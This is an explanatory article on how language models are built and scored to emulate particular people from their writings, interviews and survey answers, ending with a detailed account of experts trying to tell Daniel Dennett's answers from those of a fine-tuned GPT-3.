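# How faithfully language models can emulate specific individuals from their writings and interviews

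## What it means to emulate a particular person, and how it is done

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text by assigning a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of books, web pages and transcripts, a stage called pretraining. Most people know these models as chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude. An emulation is a language model set up to respond as one real person would, such as a dead statesman or a survey respondent in Ohio. Researchers usually call it a digital twin when they start from a large record of the person's own answers or interviews and then score the model against that person's new answers. Both differ from a personalized assistant. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, distinguish agents customized for a user, which learn the user's preferences in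 order to run errands, from agents that replicate the user's voice and reasoning.

Social scientists would like cheap stand-ins for survey respondents. Simulated people do not tire (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*), and researchers can give them scenarios that would be unethical to give real people. Companies already sell personal clones and panels of synthetic respondents. Simile, which sells such panels, closed a $100 million funding round in February 2026, according to *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026). Some AI safety researchers have also proposed running many emulations of trusted researchers to speed up their work.

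### How a model comes to speak as someone

The model generates text one token at a time. At each step it computes the probability of each possible next token given all the earlier ones, which Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) write as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁…wₙ) in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

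Much of the training text consists of people talking, and a program cannot predict speech well without modeling the speaker to some degree. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a speech by Barack Obama, which a program needs a model of Obama to continue. To turn this ability into conversation, a developer writes an opening passage that describes a speaker, perhaps adds some sample dialogue, and marks each speaker's lines with a name and a colon. The most likely continuation is then whatever someone of that description would say next. The description is the persona, and it can be anywhere from one sentence to a hundred pages long.

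Shanahan and colleagues think a language model is more like an improvising actor than one who has studied the part beforehand, because the model never settles on one character. If a user asks a chatbot to think of an object for a game of twenty questions, it doesn't pick one. If the user gives up and then regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that fits all the earlier replies just as well. Similarly, many versions of a person are consistent with any prompt, and each reply narrows the range a little.

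An emulation can give different replies to the same question, so a builder who shows only the best one has demonstrated rather little. Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel (2022), in *How far can we get in creating a digital replica*, saw this variation in a model they had trained further on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They print four of its answers to the question of what Dennett would say about whether AI could ever have phenomenal consciousness (roughly, felt experience), of which two lean towards yes and two towards no. None gives an answer they thought Dennett could give, which was to grant that AI consciousness is possible in principle while objecting to the phrase "phenomenal consciousness". Reducing the randomness of the sampling did not solve the problem. In their pilots it seemed to produce more evasions, which began by saying that there is no easy answer.

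After pretraining, developers of commercial chatbots train them again on dialogues until the model settles into one helpful character, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant. A chatbot asked to emulate Dennett has therefore already been trained to play a different character, which may well make the emulation less faithful. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite work by Binz and colleagues in which this later training made models from several families match human behavior less closely.

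### Four ways to build an emulation

The easiest way is to name a famous person and rely on pretraining knowledge, meaning whatever the model learned about that person from its general training text. For example, a user types "Answer as Winston Churchill would" and asks about a written constitution for Britain. The builder supplies no material and has no control over what the model draws on. Churchill's speeches are presumably in the training text alongside biographies, film scripts and quotations he never uttered, and no one can see which of them shaped the answer. The method is of little use for private citizens, because the model knows little or nothing about them. Gulaya (2026), in *Beyond Recall*, tried to measure how much this prior knowledge matters, using 14 public-domain autobiographies. A program used the first half of each book to write a document of about 5,000 words on how the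 author tended to judge and react, and a model then used it to predict the author's responses to situations in the second half. The document helped most with the authors the model knew least about beforehand. Gulaya's company builds such documents, and other language models did the scoring, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

A builder can instead put the person's record in the prompt. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, put the whole transcript (6,491 words on average) before each new question, and instructed the model to imitate the speaker. The method needs no training, and the builder knows exactly what personal material the model is given. It once could not be used for anyone with a large body of work because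 models could not take in enough text. The GPT-3 model that Strasser and colleagues used in 2022 could handle about 1,500 words at a time, while Peng and colleagues give each of their twins about 128,000 characters of questionnaire answers.

It is less clear whether to give the model a person's full record or a summary. Peng and colleagues found no significant difference between the full answers and a summary a tenth as long. Kinzinger and Hartmann, who built twins of 500 members of a long-running German household panel, got more accurate answers from the full history than from a summary in all three models tested, at least when they used all the data they had on each person. Their summary may have reduced accuracy because it turned the answers into a narrative, whereas Peng and colleagues' summary kept scores and percentile ranks as a series of statements.

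Retrieval suits records that are too long or too miscellaneous to paste into a prompt. Software cuts the record into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For every new question, it finds the few passages whose numbers are closest to the question's and puts only those into the prompt. Wellyanto and colleagues used this method to emulate one of their own members from ten years of personal messages. When someone asks such a system about city life, the model receives messages in which the subject complained about a city or longed for one. The method's weakness is that the search cannot find a habit of judgment that runs through all of someone's messages but doesn't show in any single one.

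Fine-tuning, finally, is further training of a finished model on a chosen body of text. Unlike the other methods, it changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its predictions. For a pilot, Strasser and colleagues used 13 of Dennett's books and 185 of his articles, nearly two million words in all. They removed headers, footnotes and bibliographies by hand, since these might make the output recognizably inhuman. They then cut the text into pieces short enough for the software (about 750 words at most) and trained the model on the whole set four times. The resulting model could not look up passages of Dennett's work, but it was more inclined to continue text the way he does.

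*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods using one volunteer's ten years of private messages. Seven of the volunteer's friends ranked candidate replies by how plausibly each came from the volunteer. Fine-tuning beat retrieval in 61% of direct comparisons, and the two together beat fine-tuning alone at about the same rate. Fine-tuning helped most with small talk, where brevity and tone make a person recognizable, and retrieval helped more with questions about opinions and preferences. This difference is plausible, but the evidence comes from one person and a small model, and an example in the paper suggests some caution about the result for opinions. Asked what films the volunteer likes, the fine-tuned model named mysteries and science fiction, the retrieval system named action and fantasy, and the combination named mostly science fiction,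 so at least one of them was wrong about the volunteer's taste.

The finding about style has better support. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing compare imitations of well-known authors written by models and by trained human writers. When the models were prompted with instructions and examples, these readers strongly preferred the human writers' imitations. After the team fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works, the same readers picked the model's version as closer to the author's style about three times in four.

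### What the source material records

Published writing is the best record of how someone reasons in public, because it contains long arguments that the person has reflected on and had a chance to correct. It contains little about subjects the person never chose to write about, and editing removes hesitations and abandoned drafts. It also includes many of other people's views. Dennett's books, for example, describe at length positions he rejects, and Strasser and colleagues worried that a model trained on them would attribute those positions to him. A body of work may also span decades, and its author's views may have changed. Guo and colleagues saw something like this in private messages, where adding older years improved the likeness up to about eight years back, after which their automatic measures of similarity leveled off and slipped slightly.

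Interviews capture things people would never sit down to write. The protocol that Park and colleagues borrowed opens by asking for the participant's life story, and an AI interviewer asked follow-up questions based on the answers. Much of the value lies in facts that help a model infer the answer to a later question. For example, if a participant mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that they probably don't have a supervisor at work. Park and colleagues estimate that the transcripts contain the answers to about one in ten of the survey questions used for scoring, and offer a basis for inferring about four in ten more. An interview leaves out topics that never came up and anything the person would not tell an interviewer. It also records how people describe themselves, which does not always match how they act.

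Questionnaires cover many topics but in little depth. The 500 questions that Peng and colleagues used to build their digital twins include 279 on personality, 85 that test cognitive abilities and 34 on economic preferences, and their fixed form lets researchers compare respondents. Questionnaires don't capture the reasons behind an answer or any topic the designers did not think to ask about. When Park and colleagues gave models either interviews or survey answers, the surveys were better for predicting attitudes and the interviews were better for work, religion and well-being. Combining them worked better than using either alone. Part of the surveys' advantage is probably that survey answers were being used to predict other survey answers. No combination of sources captures everything about a person, and Kinzinger and Hartmann describe every digital twin as a lossy representation by design.

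### Four things an emulation might reproduce

An emulation can be faithful to some aspects of a person and not to others. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for simulated individuals, separates how a person says things (vocabulary, tone, sentence structure) from what the person says (opinions, memory, logical reasoning). This is a sound start, but it has no separate category for what people do. It is more useful to distinguish four targets: a person's style, stated opinions, choices, and the reasoning that leads to those choices.

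Suppose Harold Binney, a retired surveyor, sits on a town's planning board and writes a column for the local paper in short, grumbling sentences. He tells everyone who asks that the town needs more houses, but he votes against most applications because he always works out first where the rainwater will go, and most of the sites left in town are on slopes above other houses. If a developer applies to build forty flats on a steep field, the real Binney will say he supports housing and vote against the application.

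An emulation that has only Binney's style sounds like him when it complains that the town is full, but it votes yes for the tax revenue. One that has only his opinions says in bland, official language that the town needs houses, and also votes yes. A third has only his voting record. It correctly votes no, but because it infers that Binney dislikes housing. The last has only his way of reasoning. It also assumes he opposes new housing, and it writes like a lawyer, but it checks the drainage plan first, as he would. It then misreads a contour line, concludes that the field drains safely, and votes yes. Only the emulation based on his voting record gets this application right. If the next site is flat, Binney will vote yes, and that emulation will get his vote wrong, while the one that has his way of reasoning will probably get it right.

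Real systems also do better at some aspects of emulation than others. The fine-tuned models that Chakrabarty and colleagues tested imitated novelists' style well, but the prompts dictated the content, so the test didn't show whether the models could say what the novelist would have wanted to say. Park and colleagues had a model reduce each interview to bullet points, which removed the speaker's manner of talking. The emulations still matched people's survey answers 68.7% of the time, against 69.4% with the full transcript, so predicting stated opinions seems to depend little on style. But in economic games played for real money, emulations given the interviews and surveys predicted people's choices no better than emulations given only demographics such as age, sex and race.

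Reasoning is the hardest of the four to check, because a person's actual reasons are on record only where the person has stated them, and a model can always generate some. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), models prompted to reason before voting as a particular politician produced plausible-sounding arguments that drew on the politician's own life but supported a position the politician had not taken.

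## How a match between a model and a person is scored

Researchers score an emulation either by asking judges whether its answers could have come from the person or by comparing them with answers the person really gave. Both methods usually produce a percentage. A high percentage may mean that the model has captured something particular to that person, or only that most people would have given the same answers.

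### Picking out the real answer

In a forced-choice test, judges see the person's real answer among k candidates and must pick it. The result is a hit rate:

hit rate = correct picks ÷ all picks

A judge who guesses at random among k candidates will be right 1/k of the time, which is 50% with two candidates and 20% with five. The better the emulation, the closer the judges' accuracy falls to this level. Guo and colleagues use a similar measure, the selection rate, which is the share of first-place rankings a source receives. They showed judges six replies to each question, one real and five from different systems, so equally convincing sources would each get about 17%.

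A test can also have the model pick out a person's real reply. Du and colleagues give the model a user's past posts and four possible replies to a new post, and count how often it picks the reply the user wrote. Random guessing would score 25%, and in this test a higher score is better.

The choice of wrong options matters as much as their number. In the Chinese microblog part of Du and colleagues' test, the wrong options are other users' real replies to similar posts, so a high score requires telling people apart. If a machine writes the wrong options, a judge can pick the right answer by noticing which one is human, without knowing anything about the person.

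It is also easy to read too much into near-chance results from small studies. Wellyanto and colleagues had friends and colleagues of one author chat with the author and an impersonator at the same time. They set topics such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, so that judges couldn't identify the author by asking about shared memories. When the impersonator was a language model, the judges picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds. That is not distinguishable from guessing, but it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 43% to 82%, and at 82% the judges would be spotting the model fairly reliably. In another version, the model played against the author's own friends, who were also pretending to be the author, and judges chose the model in 7 of 10 rounds. A human impersonator is a very good comparison because it shows how well someone who knows the person can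 do, but ten rounds are too few to draw a conclusion.

Other studies give judges a single chat partner and ask whether it is human. In *IMPersona* (2025), judges who knew the person accepted the best fine-tuned model as human in 44% of conversations and the best prompted model in 25%. This type of test has no fixed chance level. Wellyanto and colleagues cite an ordinary Turing test by Jones and Bergen in which real people passed as human 66% of the time, so 44% is probably a stronger result than it seems.

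### Distance from the person's own answer

Survey answers are easier to score because they are numbers. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, a newer version of their mega-study, use a common formula:

accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute error ÷ range of the scale)

The mean absolute error is the average distance between the predicted and real answers. Dividing it by the range of the scale and subtracting the result from 1 gives the accuracy. On a 1-to-7 scale the range is 6, so if someone answers 5 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

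Suppose five people answer 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4 on a 1-to-5 scale. Predicting 3 for everyone is one point off for two people and exactly right for the others. The mean error is 0.4 and the range is 4, so accuracy is 1 − 0.4/4 = 0.90, although the predictions don't distinguish between the people at all. A model that predicts 1, 3, 3, 3 and 5 exaggerates the differences between people but puts them in the right order. It is also one point off for two people, so its accuracy is 0.90 too.

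Many studies then adjust for the fact that people don't always repeat their own answers. If someone asked the same question two weeks later gives a different reply, it seems unfair to expect a model to do better. The adjustment is

normalized accuracy = accuracy ÷ test–retest consistency

If our five people reproduce their own answers at 0.95, both sets of predictions score 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 95%, even though the flat prediction is clearly not a nearly perfect copy. Answers drawn at random would average 0.68 on this question, or 72% after normalization. Subtracting a baseline from both numbers before dividing would be more informative. With the flat prediction as the baseline, its own score becomes (0.90 − 0.90) ÷ (0.95 − 0.90), which is zero.

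A model that predicted a person's settled view could score above 100%, because the person's own consistency is not a strict ceiling. Comparing two of the person's answers involves momentary noise in both, while comparing the model's prediction with one answer involves only the noise in that answer.

### Correlation, in two directions

To separate the flat predictions from the stretched ones, we need the per-question correlation. For one question, let xᵢ be person i's real answer, yᵢ the prediction for that person, and x̄ and ȳ the averages over everyone:

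r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

The result ranges from −1 to 1. For the stretched predictions it is 4 ÷ √(2 × 8) = 1. For the flat prediction, the top and bottom of the fraction are both zero, so the correlation is undefined, and Peng and colleagues count such cases as 0. Correlation also ignores the overall level of the predictions. Predictions of 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 would correlate perfectly with the real answers despite being too high for every person. It's therefore best to report accuracy and correlation together.

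Researchers sometimes calculate the correlation across all of one person's questions instead, which makes the model look much more accurate. For example, people might on average answer three questions with 5, 3 and 1, perhaps because the questions ask about loving one's family, enjoying one's job and wanting to eat insects. A model that predicts 5, 3 and 1 for everybody will correlate at 0.96 with a person who answers 5, 2 and 1, and at 0.87 with one who answers 4, 4 and 1, even though it has no information about either of them. Peng and colleagues point out that the much higher correlation in the interview study by Park and colleagues was calculated this way.

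In practice, the two correlations differ greatly. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated both for digital twins of about 2,000 Americans on a set of psychological tasks. Most of the per-question correlations were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than those from random simulations. The correlations across questions were medium to large. Subtracting each question's mean from the real and predicted answers before correlating them would remove most of this difference, leaving only what distinguishes one person from another.

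### What to compare a score with

The simplest baseline is random answers. A score well above zero doesn't necessarily reflect skill, because random answers can also score well above zero. In Peng and colleagues' study, they had an accuracy of 0.63.

Running the same model without the person's data shows how much of the score comes from the model's general idea of what people say. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had four models complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as particular Facebook users, based on the users' posts. They compared the results with those of the same models without the posts, and with answers drawn from the distribution of scores in the general population. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions.

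A demographics-only baseline gives the model only facts such as the person's age, sex, education and politics. Comparing results with this baseline helps distinguish knowledge of the individual from knowledge of the group. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites an analysis by Florès in which twins built from demographics alone had an accuracy of 0.765, against 0.757 for twins given up to 500 of the person's own answers. Without the baseline, the 0.757 could be mistaken for evidence that the answers had improved accuracy.

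*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) used a simple demographic lookup as a baseline, with no language model. The lookup got 58.9% of answers exactly right on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. None of the language models tested beat it, but a logistic regression got 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, which covers many countries, the language models were 14 to 22 percentage points worse than the lookup.

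The item mean baseline predicts the average human answer for everyone, as the flat prediction did in the example above. It is harder to beat than it sounds, and comparing a twin with it can reveal when the twin has only learned which answers are popular. Calculating the item mean requires real answers from other people, which a company selling simulated respondents may not have for a new question. A twin can also rank people well without beating the item mean on accuracy, as the stretched predictions do.

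The last baseline scores each person's answers against a twin built from someone else's record. If the score barely changes, the detail in the persona may have made the answers more realistic in general, but it did not make them more like this person's. In the five-person example, swapping personas leaves the accuracy of the flat prediction at 0.90, while the accuracy of the stretched predictions falls to 0.70 on average. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, explain why group results cannot replace this check. Shuffling simulated answers among the people in each experimental condition would remove all the information about individuals without changing the averages or the effect of the experiment. A panel of twins can therefore reproduce an experiment's group results perfectly even if no twin resembles the person it was built from.

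A good average score can hide poor results for unusual people, who are often the ones worth emulating. Di Cursi and colleagues calculated errors separately for people with low, middling and high scores on each trait. The models were more accurate for people in the middle. For people at the extremes, they often predicted scores near the center of the scale or were accurate at only one end. Zhang and Ma looked for the same problem by plotting the twin's error (its answer minus the person's) against the person's answer. The slope of this line is −1 for the flat prediction and 0 for a perfect twin. They found negative slopes on every task in their main test, so the twins answered too high for people with low answers and too low for people with high ones. Some of this is unavoidable, because any forecaster who is unsure about a person should hedge toward the average.

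### Who should judge

Many things worth emulating, such as an argument or a joke, have no numerical scale, so someone has to judge how close the match is. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a proposal for testing personality clones, would therefore label every result with the judge and the length and depth of the interaction. This seems right, since different judges can reach opposite verdicts on the same material.

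The person being modeled can judge the match using knowledge of their own views that nobody else has. But people may be generous to a likeness of themselves, and an overall rating doesn't require them to endorse any particular choice. In *CogniPair* (2025), 20 people watched their digital twins go on simulated speed dates and rated the twins' behavior 5.6 out of 7 for faithfulness, yet agreed with only 74% of their choices. Ten others, who watched their twins in job interviews, gave a rating of 5.8 and agreed with 81% of the choices. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often people would agree with a stranger's twin. It is better to have the person answer before they see what the model wrote, but neither method works for someone who has died.

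Friends and experts can judge a match in the person's place, but Guo and colleagues' study suggests that strangers cannot. The study asked the volunteer's friends to rank the replies, along with five strangers who had only a basic profile covering work, education and demographics. The friends most often ranked the volunteer's real reply first. The strangers significantly preferred replies from one of the systems, which gave an untuned model a memory of past messages, but systems of that type did worst with the friends. The strangers were presumably judging whether a reply was plausible for such a person, and general-purpose chatbots are very good at writing plausible replies. The study covers only one volunteer.

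Strangers judge better when they can study the person's record. Du and colleagues gave people the same four-way choice as the models, and the majority vote was right 66% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5 on the same items. Friends can be unreliable judges too. Wellyanto and colleagues found that people recognized each other in chat by writing style, personality and biographical facts, all of which a model could copy without sharing the person's judgment.

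Automatic style measures are cheap to run and give the same result every time. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), for instance, used two authorship models, programs that estimate whether the same person wrote two texts, to judge imitations of more than 400 everyday writers. An imitation can pass such a check by copying the author's wording, so *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) recommends checking separately how much wording the imitation shares with the original. It also warns that a text that fails an authorship check may still deceive human readers. Style measures cannot detect an opinion the author would never hold if it is expressed in the author's usual manner.

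### How far to trust a model as grader

Because human judges are slow and expensive, many studies have another language model do the grading. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can do a more basic task, identifying who is speaking. The models read a short exchange from a novel, a screenplay or an educational video and chose the speaker from four or five candidates. The best model got 68.8% right. In one case, Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, and someone replies in a measured tone. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Hermione a 75% probability and Ron, the correct answer, only 10%, because the tone seemed more like Hermione's. This mistake is worrying in a grader of emulations because the model let tone outweigh plain evidence of who was speaking.

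Human volunteers scored 90.8%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The volunteers answered a separate sample of questions that one model had confidently got wrong, and many of these were easy for people. The graders were models from 2025, and those trained to reason at length did better than the others, so current models are probably better at grading.

A better grader won't help if the description of the person doesn't contain the answer. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) gave models a description of a real person and asked which of two responses that person had chosen. GPT-4 was right 72.5% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. That average includes one set of items on which it scored 95% because the description largely revealed the answer. On survey opinions it was right about 64% of the time. On 300 of these opinion items,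 the majority vote of human annotators was right 63% of the time and GPT-4 62%. The descriptions were too thin for anyone to do much better. GPT-4's reported certainty gave some indication of when this was so. It was right 80% of the time on the roughly one-sixth of opinion items where it reported a certainty of at least 80 out of 100.

Even when a model grader agrees with outside annotators, they may all share the same mistaken impression of someone they don't know. A model grader may also favor text like its own. Du and colleagues had GPT-5 grade replies written by several models, including GPT-5, and GPT-5 came first, though that could be a coincidence.

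Using two graders from different companies makes this kind of bias easier to see. *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026) had one grader from Google and one from OpenAI choose between a user's own text and a machine paraphrase. When the paraphrases came from FlanT5, an older model, both graders chose the user's text in 141 of 249 cases, but in another 85 Google's grader chose the user's text and OpenAI's chose the paraphrase. With paraphrases by Claude, the overall split between the user's text and the paraphrase was close to even, but the graders often disagreed about individual items. A model grader is probably good enough to compare many versions of a system during development. Its choices need checking against the judgment of the person being emulated, or of people who know them well, before they can support a claim that the emulation is faithful.

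### Whether a twin's answers hang together

Psychologists usually infer a trait such as extraversion from a pattern of answers across questionnaire items. For example, people who call themselves talkative tend not to call themselves reserved. A digital twin could come close to a person's answers on most items and still lack this pattern, in which case its extraversion score would not mean what a person's does. Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, has standard checks for this, and Zhang and Ma applied several of them to digital twins.

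One study had four models answer a 44-item personality questionnaire as real people, under seven conditions that varied the amount and kind of personal information the models were given. It then drew a network for each group, simulated or human, linking items whose answers rose and fell together after accounting for the other items. The first comparison is whether the items form the same clusters in the models' answers as in the people's. Gemma-4-31B-it, an open model from Google, reproduced the expected five clusters in all seven conditions, but Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in only one.

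A stricter check, called metric invariance, tests whether each item is as strongly related to its cluster in twins as in people. No model passed on this questionnaire under any condition. More than half of the items differed, and the relationships were often stronger in the twins, which suggests that the twins answered more consistently than people do. On a second questionnaire with a different sample, fewer than half of the items differed. So even a twin that matches someone's openness score may have given a different mix of answers.

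Zhang and Ma also checked whether trait scores were related to other psychological measures in the same way for twins as for people. Twins given richer information matched people more closely on this test. A selection of answers relevant to personality worked nearly as well as the full record, while demographics alone did worse.

These checks evaluate the twins as a population. The clusters and the relations between traits would be the same if every twin were assigned to the wrong person. Passing the checks is therefore evidence that twins answer like people in general, but per-question correlations are still needed to show that each twin answers like the person it models.

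A model can also be scored on whether it reproduces the errors people typically make. Zhang and Ma tested 16 effects from research on biased judgment, and each of the six models reproduced between 5 and 11 of them. In one scenario, about 45% of people refuse a vaccine because they would rather do nothing than risk causing harm, but fewer than 10% of twins refused in each of the five models with reported figures. In another task, people see a number before estimating how many African countries there are, and their guesses normally shift toward that number. Twins run on Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, more than 99.9% of the time.

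Zhang and Ma had four models answer an August 2020 survey as its respondents. They varied what the prompt said about the date and the pandemic, in some versions replacing COVID-19 with a made-up "BEIGUO pandemic". Accuracy hardly changed for three of the four models, although the models usually recognized the dates and events when asked about them. Their predictions evidently came from each person's stable profile, so a good score on one survey is weak evidence that a twin would change its answers when events changed the person's mind.

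## Can experts tell the model from the person? The Daniel Dennett experiment

The pilot models of Daniel Dennett led to a larger experiment, in which people who knew his work tried to pick out his answers from a model's. Dennett, who died in 2024, was an American philosopher who wrote about minds, machines and free will for more than fifty years. He gave the team his writings and agreed to answer the same questions as the model. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) reports the results. The experiment is old by the standards of the field, but few other studies have had judges who had spent years studying how the person thinks.

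### Building the quiz

For the experiment, the team fine-tuned the full-sized GPT-3 in March 2022 on 15 of Dennett's books and 269 of his articles, about three million tokens in total. They trained the model on this text four times over. Two of the three pilots had used a version of GPT-3 a tenth the size. Strasser and colleagues thought its better answers were nearly as good as a first-year student's essay on Dennett.

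Dennett answered ten questions with a short paragraph each. One asked whether human beings have free will, another whether dogs and chimpanzees feel pain, and another what he found interesting in the work of David Chalmers, a philosopher who disagreed with him about consciousness. The model then received the same questions. Its prompt labeled each question as an interviewer's and ended with Dennett's name and a colon.

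Judges could have spotted Dennett by length alone, so the team matched the model's replies to his in length. If Dennett's reply was X words long, Schwitzgebel cut the model's reply at the first full stop after X − 5 words (Schwitzgebel 2022, *Results*). He discarded replies shorter than X − 5 words and any that contained the word "Interviewer" or "Dennett". About a third of the output failed one of these tests. The first four replies to pass for each question went into the quiz, regardless of quality. He also made the quotation marks and dashes uniform, though one reader still tried to identify Dennett by his dashes and scored six out of ten. Schwitzgebel later noticed that three of the 40 replies broke the length rule, but leaving out those three questions would not have changed the results much.

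Because of the rule, the model's replies stopped wherever the count ran out. One of its replies about free will begins a list of different types of freedom and ends after describing the first. Dennett wrote his replies to be short, and the two that Schwitzgebel published end on a joke. A careful judge could have noticed the model's abrupt endings without knowing anything about Dennett.

A model trained on four passes through the same books might recite them, in which case the quiz would only have tested whether experts recognize Dennett's own sentences. The team checked the model's replies for copied text, and Schwitzgebel stated the result in the title of a blog post, *GPT-3 Can Talk Like the Philosopher Daniel Dennett Without Parroting His Words* (2022).

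### How well the judges did

The team recruited 25 experts on Dennett's work, whom Dennett or Strasser nominated and contacted directly. For each question, the experts saw five answers in random order, picked the one they thought was Dennett's, and rated all five for how much they resembled what he might say. Guessing would have given 20% correct. The team had predicted that the experts would get at least 80%, but they got 51%. None got all ten questions right, and only one got nine. Most got between three and eight.

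Another 302 people took the same quiz through Schwitzgebel's blog and got 48% right, almost as many as the experts. More than half reported a graduate degree in philosophy, and nearly two-thirds had read over a hundred pages of Dennett. The last group was 98 people with college degrees from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They each saw five questions and were told only that a well-known philosopher had written one of the answers to each. They averaged 1.2 out of 5, or 24%, despite the offer of an extra dollar for getting three right.

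An expert could score about 51% by recognizing Dennett's answer 39% of the time and guessing at random otherwise. An expert who could always rule out three of the model's four answers, but had to guess between the fourth and Dennett's, would average 50%. The votes on the hardest question look more like the second pattern, because 24 of the 25 experts chose among the same three answers.

The experts also rated the answers on a scale from 1 ("not at all like what Dennett might say") to 5 ("exactly like"). Dennett's answers averaged 3.5 and the model's 2.3, according to the preliminary figures in *Results*. The model's average is close to "a little like", and it combines some answers that fooled many experts with others that fooled almost nobody. The gap may be slightly too large, because the experts rated the answers just after guessing which one was Dennett's, and people tend to rate their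 own pick highly. Still, Dennett's own average was well short of 5, so even experts who had read him for years found much of what he actually wrote only somewhat like him.

Because the model's answers were so uneven, the 51% is hard to apply to other situations. One reader of the blog suggested that if an expert had hand-picked the best quarter of the model's replies, the judges would have done barely better than chance. Schwitzgebel agreed that their score would probably have fallen, but doubted it would have fallen that far. Someone who asks such a model a question and reads one reply, without an expert to choose for them, gets a typical reply, which experts judged to be only a little like Dennett. They may have no way of knowing whether it is one of the good ones.

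It is also unclear how much of the judges' success came from knowing Dennett's philosophy. One reader noticed that Dennett used first names for people he knew, whereas the model, trained on books, used surnames. Another got eight out of ten partly by ruling out answers that contained "I think", which the model used a lot. A third, who had never heard of Dennett, correctly suspected that some answers were his because they changed direction suddenly, but a fourth thought one of these changes, a joke, was typical of GPT-3. These are anecdotes from people who chose to comment, but they may help explain why the blog readers did almost as well as the experts.

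The success rate also varied by question, from 5 experts out of 25 on the hardest to 20 out of 25 on the easiest. Everyone judged the same 40 replies. Recruiting more experts would have measured more precisely how hard those replies were to tell from Dennett's own, but it wouldn't have shown how the model would do with other questions or with new replies to the same ones.

### The question about robots

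The hardest question was whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs, what it would take, and whether there is an important difference between human beings and something like a chess-playing machine, to which we may ascribe beliefs as a convenient fiction. Schwitzgebel reported the experts' votes as follows.

| Answer, in brief | Written by | Experts who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Some robots already have beliefs and desires, and Rodney Brooks's group at MIT is building machines with the relevant abilities | Model | 11 |
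| A chess computer differs importantly from a person, but not in having some special inner representation | Model | 8 |
| Existing machines have no beliefs because they cannot act on them, and the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby | Dennett | 5 |
| Such a robot is possible but very difficult, and perhaps nobody is working on one | Model | 1 |
| We should build a robot that has beliefs and can work out what it ought to do | Model | 0 |

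Five out of 25 is the number expected from guessing. On free will, 11 experts similarly chose the model's reply, which was about different types of freedom. Dennett's own reply was that you show you have free will by asking for reasons and weighing them, and that if you lost that freedom "we'd have to institutionalize you". As a compatibilist, Dennett thought free will could exist even if earlier causes determine everything we do. Compatibilists commonly distinguish kinds of freedom, so the experts' choice was reasonable.

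On the robot question, the popular answer and the real one seem to disagree. In *DigiDan's "Mistake"* (2025), named after the team's nickname for the model, Schwitzgebel argues that the experts were not at fault. In the 1970s and 1980s Dennett was perhaps best known for the view that to have beliefs is just to be something whose behavior we can predict by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. He called this way of predicting behavior the intentional stance. A chess program easily counts as having beliefs on this view, because supposing that it believes its queen is under threat and wants to protect her is a far better way to predict its next move than studying the electronics. In those years Dennett also liked to mention Brooks's robots, as the model's answer does.

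Schwitzgebel says that Dennett had become much more skeptical about AI by the end of his career and was warning about "counterfeit people". Because these later writings were a small part of Dennett's published work, Schwitzgebel thinks the model's answer was arguably truer to that work as a whole than Dennett's own answer was. If he is right, the experts avoided the real answer because they knew Dennett's books.

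Another possible explanation for some of Dennett's apparent change of mind is that he squeezed a complicated view into two sentences. Schwitzgebel reported in 2022 that Dennett had told him he wished he had added a sentence to his reply, because he still held that chess computers are agents of a very limited sort, whose moves we can predict from the intentional stance. That sentence would have brought his answer much closer to the model's, which also mentions robots in "limited and simplified environments". Dennett's warnings about counterfeit people don't settle whether he changed his mind either, because they are mainly about machines passing as human, and someone could worry about that while still thinking that a chess program has beliefs.

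Other readers blamed the way Dennett had written his replies. One thought the line about having a baby looked like a computer glitch. The philosopher P.D. Magnus complained that the reply doesn't address the question, which was about what we could build, not what we have built. He wondered whether Dennett would have answered differently in an ordinary interview. Schwitzgebel replied that people often don't answer the question in interviews either, but he accepted that some of the noise in the experiment came from Dennett's side.

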